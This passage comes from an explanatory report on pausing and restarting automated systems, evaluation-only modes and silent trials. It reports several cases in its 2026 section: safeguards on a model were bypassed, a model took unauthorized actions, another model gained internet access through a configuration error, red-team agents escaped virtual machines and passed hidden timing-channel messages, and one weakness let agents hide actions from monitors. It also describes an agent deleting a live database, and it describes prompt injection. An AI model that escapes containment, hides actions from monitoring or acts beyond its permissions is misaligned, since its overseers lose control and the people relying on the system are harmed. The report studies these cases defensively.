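In the large region us-central1, the restart caused a second failure. As Service Control's many copies restarted, they all accessed the same database table and overloaded it. BestHub's summary of Google's findings lists the lack of randomised backoff among the causes. According to Cyber Security News, most regions recovered within two hours, but us-central1 took longer. Customers there probably waited longer for the restart than for the halt.

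### AWS, October 2025

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began in software that updates DNS, which translates the name of a service into the addresses of its servers. DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, so AWS manages them automatically. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a component called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for sending traffic to the available servers, and three Enactors, each in a different group of data centres, apply the plans.

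In *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Kazuya transcribes a talk in which Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team gives some further details of the fault, which developed in five steps.

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied. It made this check only once, at the start.
2. It then repeatedly failed to get the lock it needed to make changes, and fell far behind.
3. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
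4. The slow Enactor finally got the lock and wrote its old plan over the newer one. Its check was long out of date.
5. The second Enactor, clearing away old plans, deleted the one that was now in use. DynamoDB's main address in the Northern Virginia region then led nowhere.

A fresh check as part of each write would have rejected the old plan. The automation could not repair the damage because every update also saved the plan in use, so that engineers could go back to it, and the software failed when there was no plan to save. Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that the spare Enactors, the lock, the clean-up and the rollback were all meant to make the system more reliable.

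The address disappeared at 11:48 pm Pacific time. The responsible team received hundreds of alarms and needed 15 minutes to find the one that pointed to the cause. Many of its repair tools relied on the Enactors, which had stopped working. Engineers restored the DNS records by hand at 2:25 am, and customers could connect again by 2:40.

#### Restarts that collapsed under their own load

DynamoDB was working again, but EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, could not start new ones. The program that manages EC2's physical machines holds a lease on each and has to check in every few minutes to keep it. The checks depend on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since midnight. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew all the leases. There were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue, and AWS says the program could not make progress.

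The short-lived permits recommended earlier for the refund system carry the same risk. Suppose 1,000 workers ask for new permits at once, the control program answers ten requests a second, and each worker gives up after 30 seconds and asks again. The program serves 300 workers in the first 30 seconds. It spends the next 70 seconds answering the other 700 workers' first requests, which they have already abandoned. By then their second requests have expired too, so the program stays fully busy without giving any more workers a permit.

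AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 am engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting selected copies of the program, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 am. That released a second backlog of work, this time network settings for new servers, and until 10:36 am some customers received servers that could not connect to anything. AWS has since promised to test the lease recovery and to limit incoming work more tightly as the queue grows.

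#### What AWS switched off, and when it came back

The late network settings also disrupted AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, test each server's health and automatically take failing ones out of use. New servers failed the tests because their settings had not arrived, then passed, then failed again. The extra work slowed the tests, and the automatic failover began to remove healthy capacity.

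At 9:36 am engineers switched the failover off, which returned all the available capacity to service and ended the extra connection errors. They switched it on again at 2:09 pm, 19 minutes after EC2 had fully recovered. They released this halt when the information the failover relied on was sound again, although the failover's code had not changed. AWS also plans to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove in this way, so a similar mistake should do less damage.

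| What AWS stopped or slowed | When | When it returned |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to start new EC2 servers (slowed) | 4:14 am, 20 October | In steps from 11:23 am to 1:50 pm |
| DNS automation for DynamoDB, worldwide | By 5:38 am, 20 October | First region by 24 October, all regions by 28 October |
| Automatic failover of load balancers | 9:36 am, 20 October | 2:09 pm the same day |

AWS kept the DNS automation off for much longer because the automation itself was faulty. Engineers did not yet know the exact sequence of events, but they knew that the failure could happen in any region. They could wait because the existing DNS records still worked and DynamoDB did not urgently need more capacity. AWS said in its written summary that it would fix the fault and add protections against incorrect plans before turning the automation back on.

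AWS turned the automation back on. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* relied on the written summary and described the fault as still unfixed, but Howard gave dates for the repair in the talk. The team had a validated fix by 22 October, installed it in the first region by 24 October, and had the automation running again in every region by 28 October.

Ordinary tests might run a million times without hitting the timing that caused the outage. The team therefore built a formal model, a mathematical description of every state the system can reach, and had a computer search it for states that break the rules. Kazuya's transcript records that the original design passed. Later changes to the code had introduced the fault, so the team also used an AI tool, Amazon Q, to compare the model with the running code. Some of the differences it reported were only simplifications in the model,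 and engineers had to separate those from the real fault. After the repair, they ran the comparison again.

AWS restored its customers' service within a day and the automation about a week later. Other operators can also restore service before automation. The retailer, for example, can have staff pay refunds from the first hour of a halt, which gives the engineers time to find the cause.

### Two staged returns in 2026

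After halts in 2026, Anthropic had to restore customers' access to finished models, and OpenAI had to restart the training of new ones.

The US government's export-control order of 12 June led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They share the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

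Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones could do the same, which suggests that the bypass added little danger. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks such requests. The classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old safeguards did. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

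The models came back in steps. Mythos, the less restricted model, returned first, but only to a small number of known US organisations, which the government approved on 26 June. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, which permitted the wider restart that Anthropic then carried out separately. Anthropic made Fable available on its own products the next day, with access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. Perez describes this as a structured reopening that depended on evidence, a process that current AI laws almost entirely neglect.

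After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused all work in its research clusters in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It first restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then decided for each job whether it could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

In August, OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first. Many jobs involving its Astra model were still waiting, and its largest planned training run was on hold while the safeguards were tested on smaller runs. Anthropic paused some of its own training after security incidents and also resumed it in stages. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of that work had resumed by September, while some high-risk environments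 still needed a manual review or better monitoring.

In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of the restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October.

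The agents' attacks were a harder test than a replay of the September incident because they could reveal new routes. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that some agents escaped the virtual machines meant to contain them. Others passed messages by altering data in a processor's short-term memory and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that models in development may not have finished their safety training, so containment is more important for them than for released products.

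| | Fable 5 | OpenAI's frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Who ordered the halt | US government | OpenAI |
| Who could release it | The government, after which Anthropic could restart | OpenAI |
| Main evidence for release | A classifier that blocks the reported bypass | Repairs after AI agents attacked the environment |
| Outside test of the repair | Yes, by a government body | None reported |
| Limits after the restart | More requests blocked, cloud services later | No internet access |

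Anthropic had the easier problem, because it knew which technique to block and could measure how often the new classifier blocked it. OpenAI had to guard against routes that nobody had found yet. No outside party had its own hold on OpenAI's system, although outsiders had reason to look closely. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported in October that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times adds that OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

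OpenAI now trains its frontier models on stored copies of web pages. This protects better than the monitoring it added in August, because a model that evades the monitor still has no direct connection to the internet. But the escapes from the virtual machines show that isolation can fail too. OpenAI will keep the restriction until improved safeguards "justify broader internet access", according to Engadget, but OpenAI has not said what improvements would be enough.

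## Evaluation-only mode: how decisions are made but not carried out

Evaluation-only mode suits both a new system that has never acted and one restarting after a repair. In either case, the software at the execution boundary has to record each intended action in enough detail for someone to judge it later.

### Intercepting a decision

For the refund system, the interception could work like this:

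```
when a claim arrives:
    inputs = a copy of the claim, the order history and the refund policy
    action = the system's decision on those inputs
    save the inputs, the action, the system's version and the time
    read the mode for this type of action
    if the mode is exactly "live":
        check for a halt, then send the action
    else:                         # evaluation-only, missing or unreadable
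        mark the record "not carried out"
        staff decide the claim
```

In evaluation-only mode, staff should receive each claim as soon as it arrives. If they had to wait for the system under test, a crash would delay real customers' claims.

The program saves the record before it reads the mode, so a crash at the next step cannot erase the decision. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) proposes the same order for agents that can acquire new tools as they run. The software stores each intended action before sending it. If a crash leaves the result unclear, the software marks the action as unknown instead of blindly resending it.

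The record needs to include the inputs because the data behind a decision can change. Suppose the system refuses a refund at 2:00 because the returned parcel has not arrived, and the warehouse scans the parcel at 2:30. Someone who checks the order at 5:00 would think the system had made a mistake. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* recommends saving each prediction when the system makes it, because reconstructing it later from logs is unreliable. The guide also recommends recording who or what made any later correction, since an automatic edit is weak evidence of the right answer.

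The version matters for a similar reason. If someone updates the refund policy halfway through a trial, the records from before and after the update come from two different systems. Keeping all this takes little storage. At 1,200 decisions an hour and, say, 20 kilobytes a record, the retailer would store about 576 megabytes a day.

### What is real in each variant

Engineers use the names "shadow", "silent", "dry-run" and "staged" loosely. It is more useful to ask which parts of a trial are real.

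| Variant | Cases | Where the system's decision goes | Who decides the real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Past | A log | Nobody, because the case is closed |
| Silent running | Live | A log that the staff deciding the cases do not see | Staff or the existing program |
| Preview | Live | A list of proposed actions for a reviewer | Staff or the existing program |
| Advice | Live | The screen of the person deciding the case | That person |
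| Disposable copy | Live or invented | A copy of the live service, which the system really changes | Staff or the existing program |

Replay is the easiest method to repeat. The retailer could run last month's 864,000 claims through every new version of the system before giving it live claims. But the replay has to use the data as it stood at the time of each claim. If the system reads today's order history, the history will show that staff have already paid most of the valid claims, and the system will refuse them as duplicates.

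Silent running avoids this problem and exposes the system to late data, missing records and sudden rushes. In a preview, someone also reads the proposals and can spot a strange one the same day. Advice is the least contained of the five, because a busy employee may carry out a bad recommendation without checking it.

### GitHub's staged mode

GitHub, which hosts software projects, has built evaluation-only mode into Agentic Workflows, a product it released as a public preview in June 2026 (GitHub, 2026). A project's owners describe a task in plain language, and an AI agent performs it automatically, for example whenever someone reports a bug. The agent can propose comments, issues (entries in the project's list of bugs and tasks) and pull requests (code changes that maintainers can review and accept).

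GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) sets out how a proposal becomes an action.

1. The agent reads the project with read-only permission and calls a tool such as "create issue".
2. A gateway checks the format of the request, adds it to a file and replies "success". The reply confirms only that the gateway has recorded the request.
3. The agent finishes its work, and GitHub passes the file to a separate job that can have write permission.
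4. That job counts the requests, removes dangerous content and checks that the agent has chosen a permitted target. If the limit is three issues and the agent has asked for four, the job rejects all four.
5. The job creates the issues or, in staged mode, writes a preview of them.

The agent finishes before any of its actions are carried out, even in live operation, so staged mode does not have to give it a simulated result. Many other agents do need one. Suppose a refund agent requests a payment, looks it up and then emails the customer. If evaluation-only mode returns "paid", the agent will look for a payment that does not exist and may request it again. If it returns "not carried out", the agent may do something it would never do in live operation. The retailer can avoid both problems by making the payment and the email the agent's last steps and holding them until the agent has finished.

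GitHub's agents sometimes need to refer to something they have only proposed, such as a new issue they want to comment on. The gateway accepts a temporary name for the issue, and the later job replaces that name with the real number.

#### Choosing what to stage

GitHub's *Staged Mode* explains that one setting, `staged: true`, turns every built-in action into a preview. The run's summary shows the full text of each proposed issue or comment, its labels and, for a pull request, the code changes. The owner can adjust the instructions and rerun the task until the proposals look right.

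The owner can also stage a single type of action, which allows a project to enable its actions type by type:

```
safe-outputs:
  staged: false              # carry out actions in general
  create-pull-request:
    staged: true             # only preview code changes
  add-comment:               # carry out comments
```

A type's own setting overrides the general one, which is convenient in a trial but risky in an emergency. If an owner sets `staged: true` at the top to stop a misbehaving agent, any type with its own `staged: false` will stay live.

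Mixing live and staged actions can also produce false statements. With the settings above, an agent might propose a code change and post a comment saying that it has opened a pull request when no pull request exists. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes a partial remedy. The agent can mark the comment as dependent on the pull request, and because a staged action does not count as a success, the job will not post the comment. But marking the dependency is optional, so the owner cannot rely on it.

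#### Custom jobs that have to check for themselves

A project can add its own jobs for services that GitHub's built-in actions do not cover, such as the workplace chat service Slack. These jobs run after the agent finishes and can use the project's passwords and keys. In staged mode GitHub still runs them, but sets a variable called `GH_AW_SAFE_OUTPUTS_STAGED` to "true". Each job has to read the variable and decide not to act:

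```
if GH_AW_SAFE_OUTPUTS_STAGED is "true":
    write a preview
    stop
send the message to Slack
```

A developer can easily forget the first three lines. GitHub's *Custom Safe Outputs* tells developers to include the check, but its main examples, which post to Slack and to the note-taking service Notion, leave it out. Anyone who copied either example and turned on staged mode would still send real messages. The product's front page says staged mode previews every output "without writing anything", which is true of the built-in actions but not of a custom job that doesn't check the variable.

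### Shadow evaluation

A preview shows what the system would do but does not test whether the software can do it. GitHub recommends a further stage, which it calls shadow evaluation, when the act of writing could itself go wrong. The workflow makes real changes, but to a temporary project that nobody depends on. (Elsewhere "shadow mode" usually means silent running, so an operator should check which meaning a supplier has in mind.)

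The refund system could fail at this stage even if every decision were correct. Suppose two workers pick up the same claim at once. Each proposes a valid $50 refund, and a reviewer who sees only one of the proposals will approve it. If both workers send their payments to a test account at the provider, the retailer can see whether the provider rejects the second one. The same test would reveal an expired key or a currency field in the wrong format.

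GitHub suggests shadow evaluation for problems such as simultaneous or duplicate changes, permissions, and writes that cross from one project to another. Staged mode is usually enough when the main doubt is about the agent's judgement. GitHub also advises keeping the copy of the project small and disposable, and treating the live project as the only authority on what happened. Otherwise people may start to rely on the copy, and its errors will then affect real work.

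The test copy has to be actually separate from the live system. The PocketOS agent was supposed to be working in a test environment when it deleted the company's live database. A test system should therefore have credentials that the live service rejects. Its copy of the customer list also needs invented email addresses, or a test that sends email will reach real customers.

### An autoscaler that only recommends

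Evaluation-only mode is also useful for software that manages other software. Kubernetes runs programs in units called Pods, and each Pod reserves memory and processing power. The company pays for unused capacity if the reservation is too large, and the program may slow down or crash if it is too small. The Vertical Pod Autoscaler adjusts these reservations automatically.

Kubernetes' *Vertical Pod Autoscaling* describes three components. The recommender calculates a target, with a lower and an upper bound, from past and current resource use, including crashes from lack of memory. The updater changes Pods already running, often by shutting them down so that replacements can start. The admission controller applies the target to each Pod as it starts.

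In "Off" mode, the recommender does the same calculations and stores the results, but the autoscaler does not apply them. Suppose a Pod reserves 4 gigabytes of memory and rarely uses more than one. An engineer might find a stored target of 1.2 gigabytes, compare it with what they know about the program's busy periods, and decide whether to change the reservation by hand.

"Initial" mode belongs with the partly enabled states. Although the autoscaler never changes a running Pod, it applies its recommendation to every new one, and Pods restart after crashes and routine updates. A bad recommendation could therefore take effect at a time nobody chose, such as the middle of the night.

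Switching from live operation to "Off" does not restore the old reservations. Deckhouse, a Kubernetes platform, warns that Pods keep the last values the autoscaler set, which can confuse engineers who expect the values in their own configuration files. An engineer who then compares the recommendations with "our current settings" may be comparing them with the autoscaler's own earlier choices.

### How effects leak out

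An evaluation-only system can affect the outside world even if the boundary blocks every payment.

#### Paths around the block

A custom job that ignores the staged variable is one example, and the refund system's second interface for store credit would be another. Shared memory is easier to overlook, because developers may not think of saving a note as an action. Suppose the agent under test writes "refunded on 3 May" in notes that a live agent also reads. No money went out, but when the customer asks again, the live agent finds the note and refuses the claim.

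GitHub's specification addresses a related danger, that a less trusted run could plant false information for a more trusted one. Each level of trust has its own store, and less trusted runs cannot write to the stores that more trusted runs read. The retailer could separate its evaluation-only runs from its live ones in the same way.

#### Reading that changes something

GitHub's specification bars staged runs from writing to GitHub but lets them read, which is reasonable when reading changes nothing. In other systems, reading can have side effects. Opening an email may mark it as read, a credit check may leave a trace on the customer's file, and taking a message from a queue often removes it.

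For the refund system, the queue is the most serious of these. If the system under test takes claims from the same queue as the staff, every claim it reads disappears from their list. The system records a decision that nobody carries out, and the customer never gets an answer. The retailer needs to give the system its own copy of each claim.

#### Messages to real people

The boundary should block messages as well as payments, although developers may consider messages harmless because they do not change any data. A refund agent that asks a customer for a photograph of a broken lamp has already acted, and one that writes "your refund is on its way" has made a promise. If the agent cannot decide without the customer's reply, its record for that claim should end with the question it would have asked.

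#### Load and cost

An evaluation-only system does nearly all the work of a live one. In GitHub's staged mode, the agent completes its full analysis, so the owner pays the usual model fees. If each refund decision costs five cents, the retailer spends $60 an hour, or $1,440 a day, on top of the wages of the staff who decide the same claims.

The trial also competes with live work for shared services. Suppose each decision needs five lookups in the order database. Silent running adds 6,000 lookups an hour, which the database can probably handle. Replaying last month's claims adds 4.3 million lookups, which could slow the shop for customers if the replay runs at full speed. Using a separate copy of the database or limiting the replay's speed prevents this.

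Agents' demand on such services can also jump unexpectedly. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) reports that workflows in one of GitHub's own projects made about 80,000 calls to its interface at a peak on 20 May, and 10,619 on a later day. The figures are not specific to staged runs, but a staged agent still reads data, so its calls would count towards the same limits.

#### Advice that changes the comparison

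Staff who see the system's recommendation before they decide may follow it. During the refund fault, the system recommends 120 wrong refunds an hour. If staff would refuse all of them on their own but approve half after seeing the recommendations, the retailer pays 60 wrong refunds an hour, which costs $3,000, even though the system issues none itself.

The records will also make the system look better than it is. They show 60 disagreements in 1,200 decisions, so the apparent error rate is 5% instead of 10%. The retailer can prevent this bias by hiding the recommendation until the employee has entered a decision. It could also show recommendations for a random half of claims and compare the two halves to measure how strongly they affect employees' decisions.

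### Enforcing the mode with credentials

The simplest way to set up evaluation-only mode is to tell the model not to act. This is also the weakest way, because the model can lose the instruction, as OpenClaw lost Summer Yue's, or read text that contradicts it. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides commands in a web page, a bug report or, in the retailer's case, a refund claim, and the agent follows them as if they came from its operator.

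GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the company designed Agentic Workflows assuming that an agent will try to make changes it should not. The agent never receives a credential with write access. GitHub also had to keep other credentials away from it, because programs in an ordinary automated job can read one another's passwords and keys. An agent that can run commands could search configuration files and logs for a key and use it directly. So GitHub runs the agent in a restricted container and keeps the keys in separate containers, which make the authenticated calls for it.

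Hiding a tool from the model is not enough to prevent an action either. Zhang distinguishes the tools a model can see from the resources it has authority to affect, and argues that the check should happen at the operation that touches the resource. If the retailer removes "pay refund" from the agent's list of tools but leaves the payment key on the same machine, an agent that can run commands may still be able to pay.

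For the refund trial, the retailer should give the system a key that can read orders but not one that can make payments. A mistake in the mode setting would then produce a rejected call instead of a wrong payment. GitHub can preview its built-in actions for Jira, a task-tracking service, without Jira credentials, so a company can run the whole trial before it gives GitHub a Jira key.

The Notion example is harder to secure this way. It uses one token for both the agent's searches and the job that posts comments, so removing the token to block comments would also block searches. A company would need a second, read-only token. If a service does not offer one, the company can put its own gateway in front of the service to allow only lookups.

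Before the trial, staff can use the system's credentials to try to pay one dollar to the retailer's own account and confirm that the provider refuses. During the trial, a monitoring program can check the provider's records for payments made under the system's identity. The expected number is zero, so a single payment should halt the trial, without the statistics that an error threshold needs.

### When the setting is missing

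Someone may forget the mode setting, misspell it or lose it in an update. Several products then act for real.

| What is missing | What happens |
|---|---|
| GitHub's `staged` setting | GitHub carries out the agent's permitted actions |
| GitHub's entire `safe-outputs` section | The agent can create one real issue per run |
| The update mode in Microsoft's version of the autoscaler | The autoscaler applies its recommendations |

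Microsoft's *vertical pod autoscaler api reference* gives "Auto" as the autoscaler's default mode. Kubernetes now treats "Auto" as another name for the mode that shuts Pods down to resize them. GitHub's default seems inconsistent with its specification, which calls for defaults that favour security over convenience, although the limit of one issue keeps the damage small.

These defaults are convenient because most people install such software to have it act. For a system that pays refunds, though, a missing setting should mean evaluation-only. If the retailer then forgets the setting on a sound system, refunds stop and staff have to process the claims at an extra cost of $1,200 an hour, but somebody soon notices the growing queue. If a missing setting means live, the same mistake lets an untested system start paying customers while everyone believes it is only keeping records. With a 10%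 error rate, it would lose $6,000 an hour without anyone looking for the loss.

The safer default still needs an alarm, so the program should report a missing setting as a fault as soon as it finds one. Once the refund system has been live for a year, the retailer may no longer have enough night staff to take over, and a lost setting would then leave 1,200 claims an hour unanswered. GitHub's custom jobs cannot easily adopt the safer default, because they treat a run as live when the staged variable is absent. Their developers can add a second setting and send messages only when it is "live".

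## What an evaluation-only run can and cannot show

A day in evaluation-only mode gives the retailer a record of 28,800 decisions. The retailer can compare these with what staff decided to estimate the system's error rate and find many faults before they do any harm. It learns much less about what would have happened if the system had acted.

### Agreement with the current process

The agreement rate, the share of claims on which the system and the staff reached the same decision, is the easiest result to measure. It is a poor guide to accuracy because staff make mistakes too. Suppose the system is wrong on 1% of claims, staff are wrong on 2%, and they never err on the same claim. They will disagree on 36 of 1,200 claims and agree on 97%. A manager who assumed that staff were always right would put the system's error rate at 3%. A system that made no mistakes would agree with staff on 98%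 of claims, which is lower than the 100% for a system that copied every staff decision, including the mistakes.

The retailer therefore needs someone to review the disagreements without knowing which decision came from the system. In this case the reviewer would find staff wrong in 24 of the 36 disagreements. Mistakes that staff and the system share never show up as disagreements, and they are likely if developers trained the system on past staff decisions. So the reviewer should also check a random sample of the claims on which both agreed.

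A correct decision can rest on bad reasoning. Zhao and colleagues cite results from OpenRCA 2.0, a set of 500 test cases about faults in online services. Accuracy was 76.0% when the AI only had to name the right service, 61.5% when its path to the answer also had to be sound, and 20.7% for the complete set of causes. So someone at the retailer should also read the recorded reasons for some of the correct refunds. A system that approves valid claims because they are politely written will also approve fraudulent claims that are politely written.

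The survey also warns that a system can look more accurate by attempting only easy cases. If the refund system passed the hardest fifth of its claims to staff, its error rate might halve even though its judgement had not improved. The error rate means little unless the retailer also reports how many claims the system attempted.

### Weighing errors by cost

The refund example has so far ignored valid claims that the system refuses. Suppose each of these costs the retailer $80 in complaints and lost custom, against $50 for a wrong refund, and that two versions of the system make these errors in an hour:

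| | Wrong refunds | Wrong refusals | Total errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 12 | 3 | 15 | $840 |
| Version B | 2 | 12 | 14 | $1,060 |

Version B makes fewer errors but costs $220 an hour more, so the retailer should prefer version A.

Hospitals in Greater Manchester used an evaluation-only run to make a similar choice. Their software detects up to 124 kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays, and they had to decide which ones should move an X-ray up the queue for a specialist to read. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues ran the software on 13,802 new X-rays and hid the results from clinical staff (*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, 2026). They also ran it on older X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer.

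| Abnormalities that give priority | Known cancers caught | New X-rays moved up the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% |

The clinicians chose the list of 32. The longest list would have caught 18 more of the 1,282 cancers but moved about 2,200 more of the new X-rays up the queue. If too many X-rays have priority, the urgent ones wait longer. The evaluation-only run supplied the workload figures, which the hospitals could not have got from the cancer cases alone.

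### What a run without errors proves

Suppose a new version of the refund system makes 1,200 decisions and reviewers find nothing wrong with any of them. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent decisions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean run is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

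Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 1,200 decisions without an error, the retailer can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 3/1,200, or 0.25%. That still allows up to three wrong refunds an hour. A full day without an error would lower the limit to about three wrong refunds a day.

The rule holds only if reviewers recognise every error. If they miss half, the limit doubles to 0.5%. The cases must also be independent. If the 1,200 claims all came from 40 promotions, and the system tends to get all the claims from a promotion right or all of them wrong, the retailer has in effect tested 40 cases, and the limit rises to about 7.5%.

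Rare errors with serious consequences are the hardest to rule out. Suppose a bug adds two zeros to one payment in 100,000, so that a customer receives $5,000 instead of $50. The retailer would need about 300,000 decisions, or ten days of claims, for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. A limit on the size of payments would prevent the loss even if nobody found the bug.

### A clean month with nothing to catch

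A run can also be clean because nothing happened that would have tested the system. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes software that monitors a live agent. The agent writes analyses for its user and has sometimes turned an internal error into convincing prose. Once, it received an error page and produced an analysis of a "platform crisis" that did not exist. Ordinary software tests missed such failures, and people usually found them by noticing that something read oddly.

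Wu built an observer to find failures automatically. Five fixed rules, each based on a past incident, scan the agent's output. If a rule fires, a language model examines the text and must quote its evidence word for word. In tests on stored examples, the rules caught all six known failures and raised no false alarms on four sound texts. They also missed all four failures of a kind they had not been designed for. Four texts are too few to say much about false alarms, because a true rate of 50% would still produce none about 6% of the time.

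The observer then ran on live output in evaluation-only mode, where its verdicts appeared in a report but did not affect quality scores or alert anyone. On the first run, a rule meant to catch repeated filler text raised a false alarm on a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately repeated. In live operation, the same alarm would have come back every day. Wu fixed the rule that day, and the observer raised no alarms in the next 26 days.

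By the rule of three, 26 clean days are still consistent with a false alarm on up to about one day in nine. They provide no evidence that the observer can catch a real failure, because no failure of the kind it looks for is known to have occurred. Wu set the conditions for going live before reading the data, and they allowed either a clean run or a confirmed catch. That was reasonable because the observer can only lower a score or alert a person, and Wu could switch it back by changing one setting. But a clean run with nothing to catch would be weak grounds for letting a system pay refunds.

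The first 12 recorded days of live operation also produced no alarms. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, was therefore zero divided by zero, and Wu reported it as undefined rather than 100%. By 5 October another 56 daily runs had passed without an alarm.

Preparing to go live revealed more than the clean days had. Wu found that the program that started the observer never loaded the file containing the mode setting, so changing the setting to "on" would have had no effect. The observer's own tests had also been writing invented failures into its live records about three times a day for roughly two months. On the first live day, an audit found that the observer added its verdicts after the system had prepared the material for scoring, so the report did not affect scores, although it was labelled as doing so.

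Wu built the observer, judged it and wrote the report with help from an AI model, so an independent test would be valuable. But the reported faults are more believable because they count against the project. They also show why an operator should test the switch between modes as well as the system's decisions.

### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals use the term "silent trial" for an evaluation-only run whose results the doctors do not see.

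In an early example, a silent trial at a children's hospital in Toronto found a fault that ordinary testing had missed. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that sometimes clears up without treatment. The model used ultrasound images to predict which kidneys were obstructed and would need surgery. The team measured it by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

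| Test | AUC | Obstructed kidneys caught | Unobstructed kidneys cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, 523 kidneys | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same trial after the repair | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, 711 kidneys, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial, which ran from August to December 2020, the model labelled every kidney as obstructed. The team first suspected that differences in the patients were the cause, because these patients were younger than those in the original data and had a different balance of left and right kidneys. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51.

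The main cause was the image format. The original images were JPEG files, which discard some detail to save space, and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.85. The original test could not have revealed this fault, because its images came from the same collection as the training data.

The recovery looks less complete in the last column of the table. The final model had a higher AUC than in the original test but still flagged 46% of the unobstructed kidneys. The team had set it to miss few obstructions, since a missed one does more harm than a false alarm, and a summary score such as AUC does not reflect that choice.

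Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues suggest in *AI as an intervention* (2025) that comparing the two patient groups beforehand could have saved the time spent on the failed trial. Comparing the files would probably have helped more, since age and side turned out to matter little. But nobody can list every difference in advance, and running the model on live data exposes even the ones no one thought to check.

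*DEPLOYR*, a framework for running machine-learning models inside hospital record systems, describes another fault that silent trials can uncover. Developers sometimes remove cases from their test data using information that arrives only later. The retailer would make this mistake if it tested its system on last month's claims but left out those that customers later withdrew. The live system has to decide those claims too, because there is no way to tell in advance which ones will be withdrawn.

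Tikhomirov and colleagues reviewed silent trials worldwide for the journal *Nature Health* and found large differences in how researchers ran them and what they measured, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Some trials used measures with no clinical value, and others did the bare minimum and gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. Melissa McCradden, a co-author of both the review and the Toronto trial, leads a project to write formal guidelines, which do not yet exist. A supplier's statement that its product "passed a silent trial" therefore means little until the buyer knows what the trial measured.

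### Actions not taken have no results

An evaluation-only run records what the system would have done, but not what would have happened as a result. Suppose the system would have refused a claim that staff paid. The retailer can check the refusal against its policy, but it cannot find out whether the customer would have accepted it, complained or stopped buying from the shop.

Even facts that have nothing to do with the system may be missing, because people collect them only where the current process requires it. Joshi and colleagues give an example from cardiology. Doctors diagnose structural heart disease with an echocardiogram, an expensive scan. AI may be able to detect the disease from an electrocardiogram, which is much cheaper and far more common. But researchers can check the AI's predictions only for patients who also had the scan, and doctors had a reason to order it for those patients.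 The AI's accuracy on them may not carry over to everyone else, the people a cheap test is meant to help. The retailer has the same problem if its warehouse inspects only the parcels that staff found suspicious.

The Manchester study was also missing results. It was too short to follow patients until they received a diagnosis, so the researchers assumed that 1% of the 13,802 new X-rays, or 138, showed a detectable cancer. This assumption has little effect on one of their main figures, the estimated share of cancer-free X-rays that the software correctly leaves alone. That estimate stays between 78.7% and 79.9% if the assumed cancer rate is changed to 0.5% or 2%.

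The separate group of known cancers has a more serious limitation, because it includes only patients whose original X-ray report noted an abnormality. The 95.9% detection rate therefore applies to cancers on X-rays that a person had already found suspicious, and the study cannot show whether the software would catch cancers that people miss. A silent run also could not show whether moving X-rays up the queue leads to earlier diagnosis, which was the reason for buying the software.

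### Estimating results from past decisions

Sometimes the old process happened to take the action that the new system would have chosen, and the retailer knows how those cases turned out. Off-policy evaluation is a family of methods that use such cases to estimate how a new system would perform. The simplest is the inverse-propensity estimate:

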